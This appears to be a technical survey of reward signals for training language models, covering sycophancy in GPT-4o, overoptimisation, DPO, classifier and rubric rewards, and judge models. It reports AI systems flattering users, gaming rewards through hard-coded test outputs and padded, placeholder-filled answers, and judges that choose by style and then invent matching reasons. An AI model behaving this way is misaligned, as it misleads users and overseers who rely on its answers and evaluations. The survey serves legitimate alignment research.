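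OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal probably contributed to the sycophancy, because such ratings can favor agreeable answers, but it calls this an early assessment. It also names other changes, including the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

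The formula for the optimum shows how a modest change in the rewards could have such a large effect. Suppose the primary reward is 1.0 for a frank answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the thumbs-up signal is 0.5 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a model optimised for the primary reward alone gives the frank answer 98% of the time. Adding the thumbs-up signal with a weight of 1 reduces this to 50%, and a weight of 2 reduces it to 2%. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its reward weights or penalty.

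Automatic evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model seemed to like it. Their approval gave little reassurance, because the model had been trained partly to win user approval. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It has since said that it will add such a test and let behavior problems block a release.

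The account is candid, but it comes from OpenAI itself and includes no measurements. To find out how much the thumbs-up signal mattered, the company would have to train the same model without it.

### Ensembles, retraining and length control

An ensemble uses several separately trained reward models, on the assumption that they will make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table shows the results of all three methods for two answers, with half the variance subtracted in the last column.

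| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound guide | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Wrong but confident | 0.4, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

The mean still favors the wrong answer because one model scores it far too high, but the other two rules favor the guide. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that ensembles brought only limited improvements in the 2023 experiments. None of the three rules helps with a mistake that all the models share, such as a preference for length learned from the same annotators. Ensembles also take more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid this by estimating the uncertainty of a single reward model.

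Another approach is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. In the example with the wrong chair instructions, annotators would start to see the wrong answer as it became common, and the next reward model would give it a low score. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their fitted curve. If k rounds of training each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score increases by

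b × d × ln k

The second round adds 0.69 × b × d and the fourth only 0.29 × b × d. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of new answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds but remained after the fourth in every variant. In most variants, the gains shrank after three rounds, which fits the logarithm in the estimate.

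Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, though it takes more compute with every round. Restarting the policy from the original model was the safest choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The models were very small, and the gold model again took the place of people, so the study is better evidence about which variant to choose than about how much a commercial developer would gain.

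Length control changes the reward or the loss so that the model is not rewarded for length itself. For direct preference optimisation, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. A policy that can no longer gain from length can still exploit other features.

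These experiments give the most support to collecting more comparisons and retraining on new answers. Both require more labels, though a reward model is meant to reduce the need for them. Stopping early takes no extra work in itself, but a developer needs some measure other than the learned reward to know when to stop.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, starts from the optimum solved for the reward:

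r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Every policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, which can be computed from the policy's own probabilities, apart from the term with Z. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l to the same prompt, β ln Z is the same, so it cancels:

r(w) − r(l) = β × [ln(π*(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π*(l)/π_ref(l))]

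In the first chair example with β = 1, the logarithms are ln(0.45/0.1) = 1.5 for the guide and ln(0.55/0.9) = −0.5 for the vague reply. They differ by 2, as do the original rewards.

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

This is a logistic loss on the difference between two log probability ratios. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693. Suppose the log probability of the preferred answer then rises from −50 to −48, and that of the rejected answer falls from −45 to −46. The difference is 2 − (−1) = 3. With β = 0.1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is 0.554.

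Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the step is proportional to 1 minus the predicted probability, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In their tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

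### Where DPO fails

DPO stores the score in the language model itself instead of in a separate reward model, but it still makes the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. It therefore has the same problems with preference cycles and conflicting opinions.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two ratios. In the numerical example, the log-probability of the preferred answer could instead fall from −50 to −52 while that of the rejected one falls from −45 to −50. The difference is again −2 − (−5) = 3, so the loss is the same, but both answers have become less likely. The lost probability goes to answers that no annotator has seen.

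Unanimous preferences cause a different problem. If annotators always prefer the same answer in a pair, no finite reward difference is large enough to fit their preferences, so the loss keeps pushing the rejected answer's probability toward zero, whatever the value of β. The best-fitting difference is finite only when annotators disagree, and β then determines how far the probabilities have to move to produce it. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. In practice, developers rely on short training and similarities between pairs to keep the rejected answers' probabilities from approaching zero.

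Liu and colleagues describe a family of objectives that can avoid the problem. Each maximises a function of q, an answer's chance of beating one from the reference model, minus the usual KL penalty. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the function ln(q/(1 − q)) leads to the same optimum as PPO and DPO. It rises from 4.6 to 6.9 as q goes from 0.99 to 0.999, so tiny changes near certainty have a large effect on the objective. If the function were q itself, the same change would add only 0.009.

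DPO overoptimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measured quality by GPT-4's judgements, and DPO's win rates clearly rose and then fell. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the exact formula remains uncertain.

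In its standard form, DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, so the comparisons describe the policy's behavior less well as the policy changes. A separate reward model can still score the policy's new answers, even if those scores become less reliable. Liu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model can be the better choice when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions about preferences are doubtful, and that DPO is most attractive when the language model can represent the preferences well by itself.

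### Use in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. These are strong advantages for teams with limited computing power, and they help explain why open projects such as Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4 use it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has not replaced reinforcement learning, which NVIDIA used for Nemotron-Cascade. OpenAI's 2025 account of how it updates ChatGPT also describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Most commercial developers publish too little about post-training to show how common DPO is among the largest models.

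## Ordinary classifiers, regressions, rubrics and checkers as rewards

Instead of using the Bradley–Terry loss to produce a reward, developers can train an ordinary classifier or regression, run a program that checks the answer, or have a language model grade the answer against written criteria. Checkers and written criteria have spread quickly since 2025.

### Rewards that only preserve order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, not predict how often people prefer one to another. They call this property order consistency. If the learned reward rises whenever the true reward rises, the answer with the highest learned reward is also the best one.

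A model that agrees closely enough with annotators' labels provably also puts most pairs of responses in the right order, but the theorem requires much cleaner labels than people provide. With one choice of its constants, it guarantees the right order for at least half of all pairs if the model matches 99% of the labels and the annotators are right about 94% of the time. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

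An ordinary binary classifier can provide such a ranking. Each comparison gives two training examples, the winning answer with label 1 and the losing answer with label 0. The classifier scores each answer without information about the other, and the sum z inside the sigmoid is the reward.

Suppose three answers have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each is compared with the other two equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they win 81%, 50% and 19% of their comparisons. A well-fitted classifier learns these rates, and their log-odds give rewards of 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The rewards are in the right order, but the gaps between them are 42% too large.

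The classifier therefore ranks answers by their average win rate, as the Borda count does, and combines conflicting opinions in the same way. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, its loss ignores which answer each one was compared with, so if some kinds of answer are mostly compared with weak ones, the classifier scores them too high.

### The 12,000-run comparison

Sun and colleagues compared three reward models that took fixed embeddings as input: a small neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, a small neural network trained as a classifier, and a boosted-tree classifier. The answers to Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" prompts came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning. Crossing these with three ways of choosing pairs, six noise levels, four dataset sizes and five random seeds gave 12,960 combinations.

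The team used open-source reward models instead of annotators to supply the labels, then added noise so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. They used each reward model trained on these labels to pick the best of 500 answers, and measured the improvement with the open-source model that had supplied the labels.

The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry network, and their advantage grew with the share of wrong labels. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human preference data probably has more than 10% wrong labels, judging by how often annotators disagree.

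The result is surprising because the simulated annotators made mistakes with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The classifiers may have won because they overfitted less, and a different network or training schedule could change that. The comparison also leaves out boosted trees with a pairwise loss, which common tree libraries offer, although Sun and colleagues consider a neural network the only practical option for Bradley–Terry. Because the embeddings were fixed, the study doesn't show what happens when developers train the whole transformer, as they usually do.

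The team also tested comparisons between answers to different prompts. Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make more mistakes when comparing them. Comparing across prompts produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. The benefit mostly disappeared when the team paired the best and worst of ten answers to the same prompt.

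Comparing responses to different prompts could also fix the constant that ordinary preference data leaves undetermined for each prompt. A simulated annotator can easily make these comparisons because it gives each response a number, but people may find it close to meaningless to compare a guide to re-caning chairs with an explanation of income tax.

### When the size of a reward matters

The argument about order holds for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking. Sun and colleagues tested only this method. They ruled out PPO because each combination would have required training a separate language model.

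Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between rewards. In the following example, β is 0.5, and both reward functions rank three replies to a question about re-caning a chair in the same order.

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward A | Final probability | Reward B | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 60% | 0 | 7% | 0 | 3% |
| Partial guide | 30% | 1 | 27% | 1.9 | 69% |
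| Full guide | 10% | 2 | 66% | 2 | 28% |

Best-of-n would return the same reply under either reward, but the trained policies differ greatly because reward B gives the partial guide almost the same score as the full one, and the starting model writes the partial one three times as often.

Multiplying every reward by the same number is harmless if the developer multiplies β by that number too. GRPO removes such a factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation, but it does not remove uneven gaps between rewards. In a group with one reply of each kind, the partial guide's advantage is 0 under reward A and 0.65 under reward B, close to the full guide's 0.76.

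Order consistency is therefore enough for choosing among finished answers. When training a policy, a developer who replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a classifier should also check the spacing of the classifier's scores, or at least test the resulting policy.

### Ratings, attributes and ordinal scores

Absolute ratings are one way to give the spacing between scores a meaning. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 collection (2024), annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn these ratings by regression, minimising the squared difference between its output and the annotator's rating. The Bradley–Terry loss treats a pair rated 4 and 3 the same as a pair rated 1 and 0, whereas regression teaches the model that both answers in the first pair are better than those in the second.

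Ratings contain errors because some people grade more strictly than others. If a strict annotator gives a good answer 2 and a lenient one gives a poor answer 3, the regression learns the wrong order. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both answers.

NVIDIA later collected preferences on the HelpSteer2 answers and used the matched data to compare regression with Bradley–Terry. Neither had a clear advantage. The best model combined the two, training first on the ratings and then on the preferences, and scored 94.1 on RewardBench.

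ArmoRM (2024), a reward model with 8 billion parameters, fits a linear regression on a transformer's embeddings for each of 19 attributes. A small network, trained on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, then weights the attributes according to the prompt. For example, an answer that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.6 for safety would get a reward of 0.84 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which might suit a programming question, and 0.69 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which might suit a question about medicines. A developer can see which attribute produced a low score.

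Other variants keep the pairs and use how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. With d for the winner's score minus the loser's, and m for the strength of the preference, two common losses are

margin loss = −ln σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m × ln σ(d)

If the score gap d is 1 and the preference strength m is 2, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 1.31 and the scaled loss is 0.63. The margin loss favors a larger gap when the preference is strong. The scaled loss, which the HelpSteer3 team also used, gives strong preferences more weight. If one annotator prefers answer A with strength 3 and another prefers B with strength 1, the scaled loss is lowest when A's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's, while the ordinary loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

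*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. Suppose answer A gets ratings of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and answer B gets them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that A's rating is higher is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63

Training maximises this chance for the preferred answer. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the ratings are continuous and follow a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. The ordinal version can also assign high probability to ratings of both 1 and 3, which would represent disagreement between two groups of annotators. Training the policy on the average rating discards that information.

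The paper compares its models with others on four benchmarks. One of its two averages leaves out RewardBench because of known data contamination (test material in the training data). The table gives this average and the scores on the three benchmarks it includes: RMB and two parts of PPE, one covering human preferences and the other correct answers.

| Model | Parameters | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
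|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek | 27 billion | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 64.3 |
| Generative model from DeepSeek | 27 billion | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 60.6 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| Ordinal model | 7 billion | 61.1 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 64.6 |
| Ordinal model | 32 billion | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 68.5 |

The larger ordinal model has the best average only because of its RMB score. The Bradley–Terry model scores higher on both parts of PPE, including the one based on human preferences. The ordinal models also start from different transformers, so the table cannot isolate the effect of changing the loss.

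### Checkers

A checker compares the final number in an answer with a known result, or runs a program against unit tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. It uses no reward model, so the policy has no learned score to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method widely known by using it to train a model for mathematics and programming.

Such a reward contains little information. If two of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A checker can also accept a bad answer, such as a program with the expected test outputs hard-coded. Most questions have no result to compare an answer with. A program can confirm that a guide to re-caning chairs has fewer than 500 words, but not that a beginner could follow it.

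### A rubric reward step by step

For tasks that a program cannot fully check, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria. A judge model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, combine rubrics with checkers. The Huawei team trained a model that answers questions about images. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a chair and asks how many holes run along the front rail. The system works as follows:

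1. Several large language models propose criteria, and a further step merges them into a rubric. Each criterion is essential or additional and has a weight. Here, "gives the number 18" might be essential with a weight of 0.7, and "explains which holes it counted" might be additional with a weight of 0.3.
2. The policy writes eight answers.
3. For the number, a language model extracts the value from each answer and a program compares it with 18. The extractor never receives the correct value, so it cannot copy it.
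4. For the explanation, a judge model gives 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither model receives the photograph, because it could otherwise work out the answer itself and give credit for something the policy never wrote.
5. The system stretches the scores on each criterion to make differences within the group clearer. If three answers score 0.92, 0.96 and 1.00, and all exceed a set threshold, their new scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
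6. The reward is the weighted sum of the new scores, but it drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more get only partial credit. Repetitive, overlong or mixed-language answers also get zero.
7. GRPO updates the policy, without a KL penalty.

The sixth step prevents a good explanation from making up for a wrong number. Without it, an answer with a good explanation and a wrong number would earn 0.3. But steps 5 and 6 together can be harsh. An answer that scores 0.92 on two essential criteria gets zero if both scores are the lowest in its group, because stretching turns them into partial credit.

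Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three collections of questions and tested it on 15 benchmarks. The average score was 73.5 before training, between 76.4 and 77.4 after training with checkers alone, and between 77.7 and 78.2 after training with the full system. For both methods, the team reported the saved version with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the scores after training are somewhat optimistic.

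They also audited the judge with 1,000 deliberately bad answers. The table shows how often it gave undeserved credit.

| Kind of bad answer | Full system | Without the program's check | With correct values visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

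Every version was about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so testing only on those would not have shown the difference. The full system still gave undeserved credit 18% of the time on answers written to fool it, and reinforcement learning searches for such answers.

### Rubrics compared with trained reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for rubrics. The method extracts a checklist from each instruction, scores answers against it with a judge model and small programs, and uses the scores to build preference pairs for DPO. Of the methods compared on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including trained reward models, only checklists improved scores on all five benchmarks. The gains included 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which test instruction following, and 3 on Arena-Hard, a test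 of general chat.

Checklists suit instructions with many explicit requirements especially well, so these tests don't support a claim as broad as the title's. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed comparison. Its reward averages a rubric score, an overall grade from a judge model and, where the prompt allows it, the share of program checks that the answer passes. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics in advance, from the prompts alone. The table compares this combined reward with Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model.

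| Test | Judge alone, 35 billion | Combined reward, 35 billion | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, overall | 80.0 | 85.1 | 84.1 |
| – precise instructions | 61.8 | 71.0 | 66.2 |
| – staying on the question | 77.7 | 82.7 | 98.4 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 87.5 | 91.1 | 92.8 |

The rubric and program checks clearly improved the judge, most of all on precise instructions. But the trained reward model has less than a quarter of the parameters and did about as well overall as the combined reward. It also scores an answer in one pass, whereas the combined reward needs a separate judgement for each criterion. The main advantages of the combined reward are that it needs no preference data and that a developer can read its criteria.

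Weng and colleagues also used their reward to train four language models, whose average scores over five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. They compared each model with itself before this training, so the gains do not show whether a trained reward model would have done better or worse.

### How policies exploit rubrics

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) found that policies overoptimise rubrics much as they overoptimise learned rewards. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on separate questions, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers with the same rubrics. They did not train against Claude because it costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

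With the largest model and medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then, every answer ran to the maximum length, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. These satisfy a generic criterion such as "well organized" on every prompt but add almost no content.

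The stronger judge also makes mistakes. But greater strictness alone would have lowered its scores throughout, so it would not explain why one score fell as the other rose.

Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. All answers to a prompt must be scored on the same criteria, because GRPO compares their scores with each other. A variant drops similar criteria as a group. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time, while dropping them together with the same chance removes it 50% of the time.

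The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. A developer who used all the criteria and stopped at the peak would have had a science model scoring 67.5, compared with 57.4 for one who dropped half the criteria and kept training. Stopping at the right time requires a better judge than the one used for training, but that judge is needed only for occasional tests. The team ran each condition once, so the small differences on medical questions could be noise.

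### How weights distort rankings

Criteria with the same weight can still differ in influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score each criterion as the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus the average for answers that don't. Clear criteria tend to have larger gains than ambiguous ones.

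Suppose three criteria have gains of 10, 3 and 3, and the judge gives exactly its average scores. Answer A meets only the last two criteria, and answer B meets only the first. With equal weights of one third, meeting the criteria adds 2 to A's reward and 3.3 to B's, so B ranks higher although it meets fewer criteria.

With Mistral-7B as the judge, the rewards ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the difference in gains favored the better answer, and 86.4% when it favored the worse one. Rescaling the scores to make all gains equal lowered the share of groups in completely correct order from 75.3% to 70.3%, even with the true labels available. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion.

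Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. They sort all the judge's scores for a group of answers, split them into a low and a high cluster, and use the clusters' medians as the lower and upper limits. This is one-dimensional k-means with medians in place of averages. The share of groups ranked in completely correct order rose to 77.2% with Mistral-7B, and from 37.0% to 42.1% with a larger judge on a harder set.

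The method also helped in training. In three GRPO fine-tuning runs of Mistral-7B for each type of reward, the average score on WritingBench rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with the original rewards and 52.2 with the limited ones.

The paper also reports that, compared with equal weights, the benchmark's official importance weights lowered the share of fully correct orders in four of ten settings and raised it in four others. This is weak evidence against importance weights, because the study defines the correct order by the number of criteria an answer meets. If one criterion matters more than two others combined, a reward that reflects this should sometimes rank answers differently than a simple count would.

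### Preference pairs in the training of judges

Preference data is still necessary even with rubric judges. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from about 109,000 preference pairs to train a judge that writes its own rubric, compares two answers on each criterion and picks the better one. In the usual approach, the judge receives a reward when its choice matches the preference label.

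That reward can produce a good verdict with bad reasons. The table shows results on HelpSteer3 pairs, where people's written feedback provides a reference for the individual criteria.

| Training | Correct winner | Correct judgements on criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example evaluations | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Plus reward for the correct winner | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Plus supervision of the rubric and criteria | 76.7% | 65.8% |

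Rewarding the judge only for picking the right winner made it more accurate overall but less accurate on the individual criteria. The judge may pick a winner by the style or length of the answers and then fill in judgements to match. This matters for developers who rely on a rubric to explain a reward. To correct this, the team trained a separate model to judge one criterion at a time without seeing the final verdict, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with that model.

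Developers also test judges on preference pairs. RewardBench and RM-Bench measure how often a reward model or judge scores the best of two or more answers highest. Even a reward that uses no preference data in training, such as the one from Weng and colleagues, therefore depends on comparisons when its developers choose between versions.

### Rewards in developers' reports

In 2025, several developers still trained a scalar model on preferences, mainly for open-ended requests. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade used its 72-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model for RLHF and checkers in later stages for mathematics and code. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of reward: fixed rules, a judge model that compares the answer with a reference, and, for requests without a reference answer, a scalar model trained on human preferences. DeepSeek-R1 combined checkers for reasoning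 tasks with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety model was an ordinary classifier trained on individual answers labelled safe or unsafe, not preference pairs.

Other developers had already moved to generative judges. For general tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still compares answers in pairs, but the language model itself compares its own answers using rubrics, without a Bradley–Terry score. NVIDIA switched from a scalar to a generative reward model between its two Nemotron-Cascade reports. Weng and colleagues cite 2026 reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as further signs that rubrics, generative judges and program checks are used at large scale.

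Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4 used DPO instead of a separate scalar reward model. Olmo 3 then used reinforcement learning with rewards from checkers and, for chat, a judge model.

OpenAI's account of the flattery problem in GPT-4o does not give the formulas for its reward signals, so it is unclear whether any of them is a Bradley–Terry model. Published reports suggest that scalar preference models are becoming less common for open-ended tasks and are little used where a program can check the answer, but most of these reports come from developers who release their models' weights.
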